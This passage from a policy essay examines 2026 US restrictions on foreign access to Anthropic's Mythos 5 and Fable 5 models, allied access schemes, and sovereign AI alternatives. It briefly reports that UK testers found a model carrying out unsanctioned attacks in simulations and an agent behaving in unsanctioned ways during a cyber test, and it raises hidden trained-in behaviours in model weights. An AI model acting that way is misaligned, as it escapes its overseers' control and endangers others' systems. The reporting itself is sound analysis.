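| Canadian colleague at the bank | No, unless Anthropic got a licence | Yes, as an employee of a listed organisation | Yes |
| Canadian official in Ottawa | No, unless Anthropic got a licence | No, unless Anthropic got a licence | No licence needed, but only if Anthropic admits the official's agency |
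| Foreign engineer at Anthropic | No, unless Anthropic got a licence | Yes, under an exemption for Anthropic's own staff | Yes |

The first column would change if the facts were slightly different. If the Canadian analyst had held a green card, they would not have counted as a foreign person under the export rules and would have had the same rights as the American. If the American had been working from the bank's London office, the words "any destination worldwide" would apparently have required a licence even for an American citizen.

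The letter of 26 June had some odd results. The Canadian analyst could now use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but still not Fable 5, which Anthropic had made safe enough for the public. The exemption for Anthropic's foreign staff, in the wording that Axios quotes, did not exclude citizens of China or Russia. A Chinese engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco could therefore use Fable 5 when the Canadian analyst could not, even though Canada is one of America's closest intelligence partners. These rules make much more sense if the department was relying on employers to vouch for their people than if it saw nationality as the danger.

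The end of the licence requirement did not by itself give the official in Ottawa access to Mythos 5. Fable 5 became available on 1 July like any other commercial product, but Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to chosen partners, and it said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on readmitting international ones. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick's first letter had at least set out how Anthropic could apply for a licence. After 30 June, the official's access depended instead on talks between the company and the government.

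### What a ban costs

Security teams use these models to find flaws before attackers do, so a ban also takes a defensive tool away from them. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. More than 80 security executives and experts had signed by 14 June, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 signatories two days later. The signatories argued that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that it was dangerous to take away the best defensive tools without a good reason.

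These two points conflict. If other models do the work nearly as well, defenders lost little when Mythos 5 went offline. The department faced the reverse problem, since a model dangerous enough to justify the order is also one that defenders badly need. Lutnick seems to have accepted this by 26 June, when organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure were the first to get Mythos 5 back. The objection is strong against a total shutdown. It is weaker against a ban on foreigners alone, but it still matters because American and foreign companies run much of the same software, so a flaw that a Korean analyst would have found and reported also stays open in American systems.

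Excluding foreign nationals also affects the developer's own staff. Many of Anthropic's employees are foreign-born and need the models for their work, so the order of 12 June kept some of the people who build and repair the models from using them. A defender of the order could reply that insiders are better placed than any customer to steal a model, and that governments have screened staff on secret projects for generations. But a security clearance follows an investigation of the individual, while the order excluded people by nationality alone. Two weeks later the department dropped that rule for Anthropic's whole foreign workforce.

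Customers with mixed teams had a similar problem. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June to overturn the order. According to HSF Kramer, the company complained that its Canadian teams had lost access. A court could find the order unlawful without deciding whether it was wise. The practical objection is that a company cannot easily build a service on a tool that part of its team may have to stop using at short notice.

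Checking nationality properly would also be intrusive. Anthropic may know a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these shows citizenship. A business may send the requests of thousands of employees through one account. If it has built the model into its own product, the requests come from its customers, with whom Anthropic has no direct relationship. To verify nationality, Anthropic would need identity documents from everyone, including Americans, who would have to prove that they are not foreign. A passport would not always show whether someone is allowed access, because the export rules exempt green card holders and refugees.

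By Anthropic's count, Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people. A collection of identity papers on that scale would be an attractive target for the intelligence services that the department is worried about. Wired, as quoted in Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*, judged that a nationality check would be hard to run while preserving privacy. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic nevertheless changed its privacy policy during the episode to state that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. The burden also spreads to customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) told companies to consider whether they need controls on the nationality of the people who use their AI tools.

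Much of the burden of checking nationality depends on how many people use the model. For Mythos 5, which involved a hundred or so organisations, employers could do the checking, since they generally already know who holds a work visa. A classified government network needs almost no extra checking, because the clearance required for an account already establishes citizenship. Nationality rules are therefore most practical for models that a government builds or installs on its own machines, where secrecy rules mostly impose them anyway. They are least practical for a mass-market product like Fable 5, to which the department applied one without notice.

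### How long exclusion keeps rivals behind

A ban could be justified despite these drawbacks if it kept a dangerous ability from hostile states for long enough to matter. In the most direct public measurement, Anthropic gave the tasks in the Amazon report to other models. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, found the same flaws as Fable 5. Kimi and every other model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, also produced the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. China therefore did not lag on the tasks that prompted the order. A Russian officer who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have done the same work that evening on a copy of Kimi, without any company monitoring it.

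Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the tests are easy to repeat, and the open letter's signatories made the same point about Kimi. The bigger problem is that the tasks were easy. Anthropic says the bypass did not expose any of the abilities that set Mythos apart, and an administration official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level. The comparison therefore shows that the order was a poor response to the Amazon report, but it doesn't show how far Kimi was behind on harder tasks, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended software and combining them into a complete attack.

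Across AI abilities in general, the best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the best closed American ones. Shutting out foreign users can delay Chinese access by roughly that lag at most. If the lag is six months for the abilities the department cares about, a perfect ban from the day of launch would deny them to a Chinese agency for that long, until it could download an open-weight model that has them. The real delay would be shorter, because some accounts would slip through and a Chinese developer might have a better unreleased model that its government could use. The June order lasted eighteen days, about a tenth of six months.

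A six-month lead could still be very useful to defenders who spend it repairing software with a tool that attackers lack, which was the idea behind Project Glasswing. From 12 to 26 June, Mythos 5 gave defenders no such advantage because they had lost access to it too, while Chinese developers kept working on their own models. Annex A restored the advantage for the organisations it listed. A list of vetted organisations, including their foreign employees, is therefore a much better use of a short lead than a ban based on nationality. It also lets the government refuse a particular company it distrusts, as it did with SK Telecom.

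Exclusion might lengthen the lead if Chinese developers were training their own models on the answers of American ones, a danger Albergotti mentions in connection with the suspected Chinese access. But copying a model this way takes large numbers of requests, and a developer that can run many accounts under false names can also give them false nationalities.

Keeping foreign nationals out might also shorten the lead over Chinese developers. In an August letter to the administration, a group of senators supported action against misuse but warned that "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" make Chinese models look cheaper, easier to get and more predictable (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). Customers who switch would give Chinese developers money and experience. This is a forecast, and eighteen days were too short to show whether many customers would switch. Mayer Brown suggests that the department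 could keep the controls but publish the technical threshold at which it becomes concerned and apply it to every developer. Any delay to rivals ended on 30 June, but without a measure like this, foreign customers have to plan for another sudden restriction even while the models are running, so part of the commercial cost continues.

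## The case for letting allies use a model without holding its weights

On 26 June the Commerce Department adopted a vetted list that let defenders use a dangerous model while most of the world could not, but the list admitted only American institutions. Allied governments want a similar arrangement that includes them. They would send requests to a model that stays on American machines, and accept that its owner can monitor their use, restrict it or cut it off.

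Supporters of allied access mainly argue that an ally's weakness is also an American weakness. The National (2026) quotes Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, telling the June G7 summit that "our financial systems are interconnected". A German bank that clears dollar payments through New York runs much of the same software as an American bank, and an attacker who finds a flaw in that software can enter through either one. Intelligence partners depend on each other even more. A British ministry keeps American secrets on its own network, so a Chinese agency that breaks into the ministry can read them without attacking the United States. On 22 June, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries issued a joint statement on the risks AI poses, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued statement on cyber risks* (2026). By then, the American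 order against foreign users had applied to the other four countries for ten days.

Hosted access also lets the owner keep powers it would lose by handing over a copy. By default, Anthropic keeps 30 days of data from Mythos users for safety monitoring, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The owner can also give an ally an older version, permit only certain uses, or withdraw access within hours, as Anthropic did on 12 June.

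The owner cannot use any of these powers to take back an answer the user already has. The case for hosted access therefore depends on allied agencies rarely misusing the model and on the owner noticing quickly when they do. Monitoring also exposes an ally's questions to the owner. Anthropic is preparing a system that would reduce this exposure by running automated checks on requests stored on the customer's own infrastructure.

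### The trusted-partner proposal

The best-known version of this idea came up at the G7 summit in Evian-les-Bains, France, three days after the June order. It would exempt a limited number of trusted partners from the ban on foreign users. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Star, cites three diplomatic sources who said delegates had discussed the idea with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick around the opening dinner. One source said the partners could be countries or companies. According to a later version of the report, Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, wider access would help G7 countries build stronger defences against rivals such as China.

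Accounts differ on who proposed the scheme. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, credits Lutnick with pitching it, whereas diplomats told Reuters that allied delegates raised it with him. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* calls it a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure. The Reuters account is probably the safest to rely on because it comes from people close to the talks, though diplomats have an interest in appearing to have pressed the Americans. French President Emmanuel Macron certainly played a part, since he led talks on the idea with other leaders and technology executives, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

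The summit ended on 17 June without a decision on the scheme. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reported that it was still under discussion, though the leaders promised closer coordination on advanced AI and asked financial and cybersecurity officials to study the technology's effects on financial stability and jobs. The G7 Research Group, which tracks the summits' commitments, considers the digital promises made at Evian few but substantial. It notes that AI company founders and chief executives joined a working session with the leaders for the first time.

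Nine days later Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" for the organisations in Annex A, all of them American. On 30 June he lifted the ban altogether, so allies no longer needed an exemption, and the version of "trusted partners" for countries seems to have lapsed. A White House programme that gives companies early access to new models kept the name. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as highly sought after and the programme's rules as unclear to people outside the administration.

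The scheme could admit whole countries or individual organisations, and both options had problems. If the United States admits a country, every agency and firm there may expect access, including those with poor security. If it admits organisations one at a time, it can check each of them, but an allied government has no say in which of its hospitals or power companies get access. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted more than a place on an American list. He wanted partners to have a part in the process, so that they would apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

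### Foreign members of Project Glasswing

Anthropic had already tried admitting organisations one at a time. On 2 June, ten days before the order, it announced that it would add about 150 partners in over 15 countries to the roughly 50 already in Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the new partners had to meet its security requirements before they got access. Many maintain software that other organisations depend on, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

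Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* cites a Financial Times report that the countries included the other four Five Eyes members, eight more in Europe (among them France, Germany and Switzerland), and India, Japan and South Korea. Switzerland is neutral and India is not a treaty ally. Anthropic apparently chose partners more for the importance of their software than for their governments' alliances. That makes sense if the aim is to repair shared software, but less sense for a government that wants to reward its allies or keep a rival from gaining access through a third country.

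The programme's first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks, by Anthropic's count. But nearly all of the evidence comes from before the expansion, so it shows what the model can do for defenders in general but very little about how it helps foreign ones. Anthropic also says that finding flaws is no longer the main difficulty. Someone has to verify, report and repair each one, so an allied agency with access to a powerful model but few engineers may end up with a long list of unrepaired flaws.

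ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, is the best-documented foreign case. In May, thirty members of the European Parliament called for it to get access. Negotiations started late that month, and Anthropic agreed in principle in June. The order came before ENISA had access, but on 10 September a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, that the agency had Mythos 5. It may use the model only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, and did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1.

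The American order lasted only eighteen days, so it explains only part of the delay. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* counts five months from Anthropic's first announcement of Mythos to ENISA's tests. After the order ended, Anthropic still had to coordinate with the US government before it could readmit foreign partners. Anthropic and the European side also had to agree on terms. heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that these included how far the company's own access would reach into European systems, and Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* mentions arrangements for secure access on the European side. By contrast, ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. Hosted access for an ally can therefore be quick, but the speed depends on the company, the model and the US government's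 attitude at the time.

Anthropic has since found a way to share some of the benefit without giving direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background for one defined task. A customer might submit a program and receive a suggested repair, but could not ask the model to write an attack. This suits a hospital that only wants its software fixed, but not a national cyber agency that needs to imitate an attacker to test its defences.

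By November the newest version, Mythos 5.2, was available to security teams and life scientists vetted through Anthropic's verification programmes, and the published terms set no limit by country. This is close to what supporters of hosted access for allies wanted. However, Anthropic decides who passes, and Axios reported in July that the Commerce Department can still withdraw access.

### British testers with the safeguards off

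Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has had deeper access to models than most customers. The government set it up in 2023 to test the most capable models, and leading developers have voluntarily let it do so before release. In August 2026, AISI described an exercise in which it tested seven models over 122 runs on two simulated computer networks. Developers normally add filters that block dangerous requests, but AISI deliberately ran this exercise with the cyber filters off. It also gave the models access to the open internet to see what they could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have.

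The institute ran the models' agents (programs that let a model act over many steps) in its own sealed-off environment. This does not require the weights, because a model on a company's machines can send commands to software running elsewhere. So an ally can get most of what it needs for a serious security test while the owner keeps the weights.

Allies that get access can give the owner useful test results in return. On 28 September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than OpenAI's earlier models. On 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models, again with safeguards off, had broken into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. A setup error had given the models extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network, so the result does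 not show that they could break into a well-guarded company's network. AISI still judged that the result supported OpenAI's rating of both models as a "Critical" cyber risk. That judgement is useful to American officials too, because AISI is a public body that does not sell the models.

Access this deep also makes the owner dependent on the ally's precautions, because an ally whose test environment leaks can cause damage with a model without ever holding its weights. The institute has published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during a routine cyber test, apparently the August exercise, and considers the missing filters and the internet connection central to what happened. In October it described changes to its test security and the work that remained.

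In September, the White House interrupted this cooperation by asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, and explained, "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

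The official placed allied access second but did not reject it. The argument for that order is fairly good for a large group of customers, because each additional user adds a possible source of leaks while American networks still have unrepaired holes. The argument is much weaker for a small government laboratory that tests models and reports what it finds. Delaying the institute's access also delays information that American officials could use for their own repairs. The August incident might have justified a pause until the institute had improved its security, but the official did not cite it.

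The administration soon dropped the request, and developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites a Telegraph report of 11 October. The December results show that the institute has since tested at least one company's newest models, but not whether it received them before their release. A delay of a few weeks can remove much of the value of access for an institute that tests models before launch, and the institute had no agreement it could use to prevent such a delay.

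### Promises by ministers and use by NATO

On 25 and 26 August, a month before the September request, the Five Eyes countries' home affairs, interior and security ministers met in Sydney. In their communiqué, the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), they committed to work more closely with industry, "including enabling timely access to frontier models" for secure innovation and cybersecurity.

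The ministers did not specify which models they meant, who would get them, or how soon "timely" was. They only "discussed" which characteristics of a model might call for more government scrutiny, and shared lessons from their national AI exercises. Most importantly, they framed access as collaboration with companies, although two other American bodies, the Commerce Department and the Office of the National Cyber Director, could stop it. The September request came from the second of these. The communiqué is good evidence that security ministers in all five countries favour sharing, but it gave Britain nothing to enforce when the White House asked the companies to wait.

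Allies' public bodies were meanwhile preparing to use these models. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (DSIT and NCSC, 2026) describes how Britain's science department and National Cyber Security Centre were exploring frontier models for defending government systems, since tests on artificial networks are a limited guide to real ones. The two bodies published it on 12 June, the day the American order cut off foreign users of Mythos 5.

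The main military example is NATO's Maven Smart System, a version of the software that the American company Palantir built for the Pentagon to combine intelligence and help commanders plan. NATO bought it in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations, and said it includes large language models. Officers from many allied countries can therefore use an American-made AI system to work with the same classified information.

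NATO's use of Maven is weaker evidence than it first appears, because NATO bought a company's product and was not given access to a US government model. NATO also did not explain in its announcement who holds the weights of the language models inside Maven or who can change them. Maven shows that an alliance can agree on common software and on what data to feed it, but it shows much less about whether Washington would let the same officers query a model trained on American secrets. According to Techzine, NATO has also joined Project Glasswing, a clearer case of an alliance using a model that stays with its owner.

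### Legal routes that already exist

The United States has shared secrets and weapons technology with allies for decades, under rules that could apply to AI models to varying degrees.

| Route | What it lets the United States share | Who can receive it | Whether it reaches use of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| REL TO marking | Classified or sensitive information | The governments named in the marking | It covers the files a model draws on and the answers that officials mark, but not the right to use the model |
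| Bilateral security agreement | Classified military information | The other government and contractors it has cleared | It sets rules for protecting what the model reveals, but does not oblige anyone to share it |
| AUKUS exemption | Military equipment, technical data and services, without an arms-export licence | Approved users in Australia and Britain | Probably, if the model counts as a military item; not if it is an ordinary commercial model |
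| Country groups and licence exceptions | Civilian goods, software and technology with possible military uses | Recipients in favoured countries who meet the conditions | Only if hosted use counts as an export, and a special order can override the exception |

AUKUS is a defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. Since September 2024, American arms-export rules have allowed companies in the three countries to exchange most controlled military items without individual licences, provided that both sides are registered or approved and the item is not on a list of excluded technologies. Suppose an American contractor trains a model on the repair manuals for a naval radar. If the radar is not on the excluded list, the contractor could send the manuals to an approved Australian shipyard without a licence. Letting the shipyard's engineers question the model should in principle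 be no harder, because its answers come from the same manuals. But if the engineers want to use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in the shipyard's network, the exemption does not cover this, because the Commerce Department controls commercial models under separate rules.

Those rules sort countries into groups. Companies can send many controlled items to the most favoured group, which includes most NATO members, Japan and Australia, without applying for a licence each time. Most American exports to Canada need no licence at all. These distinctions made no difference in June, because Lutnick's letter covered every destination.

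The government would not need a new legal system to treat allies differently. It could write an order that exempts the most favoured country group, or named agencies within it, as it later exempted the staff of listed American companies. An exemption for agencies with cleared staff would also use vetting the two governments have already agreed on. For models a government builds on classified data, a REL TO marking and a security agreement are the natural starting point. They can settle which answers an ally may see, but officials would still have to decide whether to give the ally an account.

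### Who sets the list

Under all of these arrangements, the United States decides who counts as trusted. CEPA warns that this makes access a privilege that Washington can grant or remove at will, with allies competing for a place. Companies had the same complaint about the June list. "No one knows how these companies are picked", John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free speech group, told Hiru News. An exporter refused a licence can appeal within the Commerce Department, but an allied ministry that no company has put forward has no application to appeal.

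A country's standing with the United States can change quickly, as the United Arab Emirates' did in 2025. In January the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into groups for access to advanced AI chips and to the weights of the most powerful closed models. Eighteen close allies had the easiest terms. The Emirates fell into a middle group, with limits on how many chips it could buy. In May the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule, and within days it agreed to support a very large AI data centre complex in Abu Dhabi.

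The administration argued that the old rule treated dozens of friendly countries as second class and would have pushed them towards Chinese suppliers. Critics, including some members of Congress, feared that chips or computing power would reach China through the Emirates. They pointed to past links between the Emirati company G42 and the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, which G42 said it had ended. Both sides had a serious argument. The Emirates' location and security record did not change between January and May, but a new administration weighed the same facts differently.

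Once a chip arrives in Abu Dhabi, the seller cannot easily get it back, whereas the owner of a hosted model can close a user's account. Misjudging a partner therefore does less harm with a hosted model, which should make governments more willing to give borderline partners access to one than to sell them chips. However, because access is so easy to remove, an ally that plans its cyber defence around a hosted model will fear that Washington could withdraw it over an unrelated dispute.

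Excluding allies also harms the United States. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared crisis, such as a financial crash in which AI played a part. This harm is hard to measure in advance, but the British tests give the argument some support because they produced findings about American models that American companies and officials could use.

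### Passing answers to a third country

An ally that gets a useful answer will sometimes want to share it more widely. Security agreements usually forbid a government from passing on classified information without the consent of the government that supplied it, so Britain would usually need American consent before sending France an answer based on American secrets. Export rules can also restrict the transfer of controlled technology from one foreign country to another. For a commercial model, the contract with the company may add further limits.

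A blanket ban on disclosing flaws to outsiders would defeat the purpose of sharing a model like Mythos. Suppose ENISA finds a flaw in a program that a volunteer in Brazil maintains and that European hospitals use. Someone has to tell the volunteer, or the hospitals stay exposed. American rules on hacking software already exempt information exchanged to report a flaw or respond to an attack. But an ally could reasonably promise not to pass on a working exploit that has no part in such a report.

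Such a promise is hard to enforce. The owner can see that an ally asked for an exploit but not where the ally sent the answer. Restricting the output to repairs helps, but a skilled attacker can work out the flaw by comparing the program before and after the repair. Once an answer leaves the owner's machines, its safety depends mainly on the ally's discipline, as with other intelligence the two countries share.

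### Published powers and secret criteria

The European Union has taken a more open approach to its own access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the classified threshold in the American order of 2 June with Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents about a general-purpose model, and Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, using outside experts if it wishes, and require access to do so. (The Next Web attributes these powers to Article 55, which instead sets out developers' duties.) A developer that refuses can be fined, and can challenge the fine in the EU's highest court.

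The Commission was willing to use this as leverage. Before the powers took effect on 2 August, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it would make sure it received access to Mythos "if needed", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. ENISA had access to the model about five weeks after 2 August. The Next Web notes that the Commission has not said whether the pressure led to the agreement, and the talks were already well advanced.

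The European powers would not solve most allies' problem, though. They let a regulator inspect a model to enforce the law, but do not entitle a cyber agency to use it every day to find security flaws in hospital networks. They may not apply to a model whose developer keeps it off the European market, and they do not cover systems built only for defence or national security. RUSI also notes that the Act's code of practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining the term. The main advantage of the European approach is that a developer can read what the Commission may demand and can contest a demand it considers unlawful.

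Defenders of the American approach reply that open criteria would help adversaries. That is a good reason to keep the NSA's technical test secret, but a weaker one for hiding how Washington vets partners. A Chinese agency that knew the vetting rules could set up a company with the right shareholders, address and staff to pass. But the United States already publishes its country groups and the conditions for the AUKUS exemption, even though smugglers can study both. Those systems depend on checking whether an applicant's claims are true, and that check is still useful when the conditions are public.

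The government could therefore publish who may apply, what security they need and who decides, while keeping the technical test and any intelligence about applicants secret. Cleared officials from its closest allies, such as Britain and Australia, already read American secrets under REL TO markings and security agreements, so Washington could also show them the secret criteria and explain a refusal without revealing anything to an adversary.

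## The case for allies having models they control

If Washington published its criteria, allies would know how to qualify for access, but they still could not ensure that they kept it. In June Anthropic switched off two models within hours of Lutnick's letter. Some allied officials and companies conclude that a state should not run its defence or essential services on a model that another government can cut off so quickly.

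Suppose a European air force uses a hosted American model to decide which spare parts each base needs, and over two years the air force moves the people who used to do this to other jobs. If the model goes offline during a crisis, the air force cannot retrain them by the next morning. This could happen without Washington intending any harm to the ally, as the June order cut off even parts of the NSA.

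Allies also have a secrecy reason to control their own models, because whoever runs a hosted model can normally read the questions users ask it. President Trump has repeatedly said that the United States should own Greenland, a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark. A Danish officer planning the island's defence could hardly ask an American company's hosted model which harbours are hardest to hold. The United States applies the same reasoning at Los Alamos, where OpenAI's model runs on the laboratory's own classified network.

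These two problems have different solutions. An air force that fears losing its model can keep a weaker one in reserve and practise using it, but that does not help the Danish officer, who needs a model that runs from the start on machines Denmark controls.

### What allies said in June and what they have funded

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was among the first leaders to respond. His government had gained access to Mythos earlier that month (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*), so it lost the model within days. Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that "it is never a good idea to have one option" and that allies would be wrong to "just accept this" and not diversify (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*).

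Carney was arguing for more suppliers, a weaker demand than holding the weights. But a second American supplier would not have helped much. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the preview of a new model to the United States, according to AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI did so at the government's request, without any formal ban. An ally that wants protection against Washington needs a supplier outside American control or a copy of the weights that it already holds.

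Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, called the cut-off "another wake-up call" (Kerry, 2026, *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*). According to Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, it was the first time Washington had used what some Europeans had called a "kill switch".

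However, allies had started planning before the order. Scott and Pan (2026), in *Allies and partners*, described the kill-switch fear on 1 June and mentioned a package of technology measures that the European Commission had already released. Canada launched a C$2.3 billion AI strategy on 4 June that included plans for a national supercomputer, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. The best-known British plan dates from 8 June. The order gave supporters of these policies a vivid example and probably more money.

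The largest single commitment since then came on 29 October, when Carney announced that Canada would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI systems for businesses and governments. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), the government will pay in stages, and Cohere must keep its headquarters and legal registration in Canada and commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure there by 2030. Cohere also has a base in Europe, since it announced in April that it would merge with Germany's Aleph Alpha, according to Karadeglija's *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere* (2026).

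Canada's stake in Cohere does not give it custody of the company's models, since none of the published conditions provides a copy of the weights or a right to continued service. The requirement that Cohere stay Canadian matters more here, because it keeps the company under Canadian law and makes it much harder for the US government to shut it down with a letter. The US still has some influence, since the American chip maker Nvidia has also invested in Cohere.

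Britain has spread its money more widely. The government pledged £400 million for computing under British control at London Tech Week in June (Constantin, 2026, *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*). A £1.1 billion plan followed in September (SC Media UK, *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*), and the October budget included £700 million of AI investment for cyber security and sovereignty (Chapman, 2026, *UK Budget 2026*). These sums may overlap, so adding them could overstate the total. In August Britain also signed a military AI agreement that gives Britain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, which shows that allies can share military AI without the United States (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*).

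The smallest British contracts may be the most relevant. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) reports that on 2 December ministers named the first two winners of a scheme to buy from British AI companies. Arondite gets £3.1 million to let the armed forces swap models from different suppliers without rebuilding the systems around them. Doubleword gets £2 million to give the government 18 months' access to open-weight models on British machines, according to Military Technologies' *First Sovereign AI procurement contracts go to Arondite and Doubleword* (2026). This comes close to what Carney recommended and costs far less than training a new model.

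### The British coalition's model

Lumen Sovereign is the clearest public attempt by an American ally to build a model for its own sensitive work. The London company Cosine is developing it with advice from a coalition that includes the defence firms BAE Systems and Babcock, as well as banks, telecoms companies and the Alan Turing Institute. Vodafone's business arm joined in July, after the American order, according to Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems*. The members have signed memoranda of understanding about the design, a much smaller commitment than agreeing to buy the model.

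In *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026), Cosine promises a model that customers can install entirely on their own machines, including on networks with no outside connection. The target date is late 2026. About a third of the training is for complex software engineering, and the rest is for work such as testing cyber defences, investigating suspected money laundering and coordinating clinical trials. If the model works as planned, customers will be able to keep using it whatever Washington or Cosine does, and neither will see what they ask it.

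Cosine plans to use little computing power for a model it describes as "frontier", meaning among the most capable. It has a budget of 500,000 hours on Nvidia's GH200 chips. Isambard-AI, the British supercomputer it is using, has 5,448 of these chips and could do the work in about four days if it used them all. Meta reported using around 31 million hours on similar chips, more than 60 times as many, to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024.

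Cosine can manage with so little computing power because it plans to enlarge an existing design and continue its training. The design is a mixture of experts, a model with many parts, only a few of which process any given piece of text. Cosine's *The Sovereign Frontier Model* gives a planned size of one trillion parameters, with 49.2 billion in use at a time. The starting point is less clear. SecurityBrief UK's *Cosine assembles UK coalition for sovereign AI model* (2026) reports that Cosine will not adapt an existing open-source model. But Cosine describes "continual pre-training", which normally means further training of a model that already works. Both accounts can be true only if Cosine has a suitable model of its own.

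Cosine built an earlier model, *lumen-outpost-2026-04-27*, on Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If Lumen Sovereign had a similar origin, Britain would still have custody of it, because Moonshot cannot take back weights that Cosine has already downloaded. Custody protects an ally from being cut off, but not from a hidden behaviour that the original developer could have trained into the model, as any of the Pentagon's suppliers could. A defence ministry buying Lumen Sovereign should therefore ask where the starting weights came from.

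### Between a borrowed model and a full copy

An ally has options besides an account on an American service or a full, unrestricted copy of an American model. The table compares four of them.

| Arrangement | Who can read the questions | Who can update the model | Who can cut it off | Who could steal the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines on allied soil that the owner runs | The owner, unless technical controls prevent it | The owner | The owner, or its government by ordering it to; the ally by cutting power | The owner's local staff, or allied officials with access to the building |
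| A sealed copy that the ally runs | The ally | The owner supplies new versions and the ally installs them | The ally; the owner only through a built-in expiry date | The ally's technicians, or an intruder who breaks the seal |
| Joint custody | Whoever runs the machines, within agreed limits | Both states together | Depends on which actions need both states' consent | Insiders in either state, though one alone should not have the whole key |
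| A separate sovereign model | The ally | The ally | The ally; foreign suppliers only slowly | The ally's own insiders, or foreign spies; no American weights are at risk |

Putting the machines on allied soil changes the least. The data stays in the country, and the ally's courts and police have authority over the building. But the owner is still an American company subject to American orders, and Lutnick's letter applied to foreigners wherever they were. RUSI notes that Microsoft has promised its European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend services. That promise is useful against a long ban, but a court could easily take longer to rule than the June order lasted.

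A sealed copy can give the ally much more independence than a hosted service. The owner encrypts the weights, and only hardware that checks it is running approved software can decrypt them. Allied staff can then use the model on an isolated network but can't copy its weights. The ally's independence depends largely on how often, if ever, the copy needs a new code from the owner to keep running. If it needs one every day, the ally is little more secure against being cut off than it would be with a hosted service. If a code lasts a year, the ally has up to a year to find a replacement after a quarrel. The owner could also limit its risk by installing last year's model and offering the newest one only as a hosted service.

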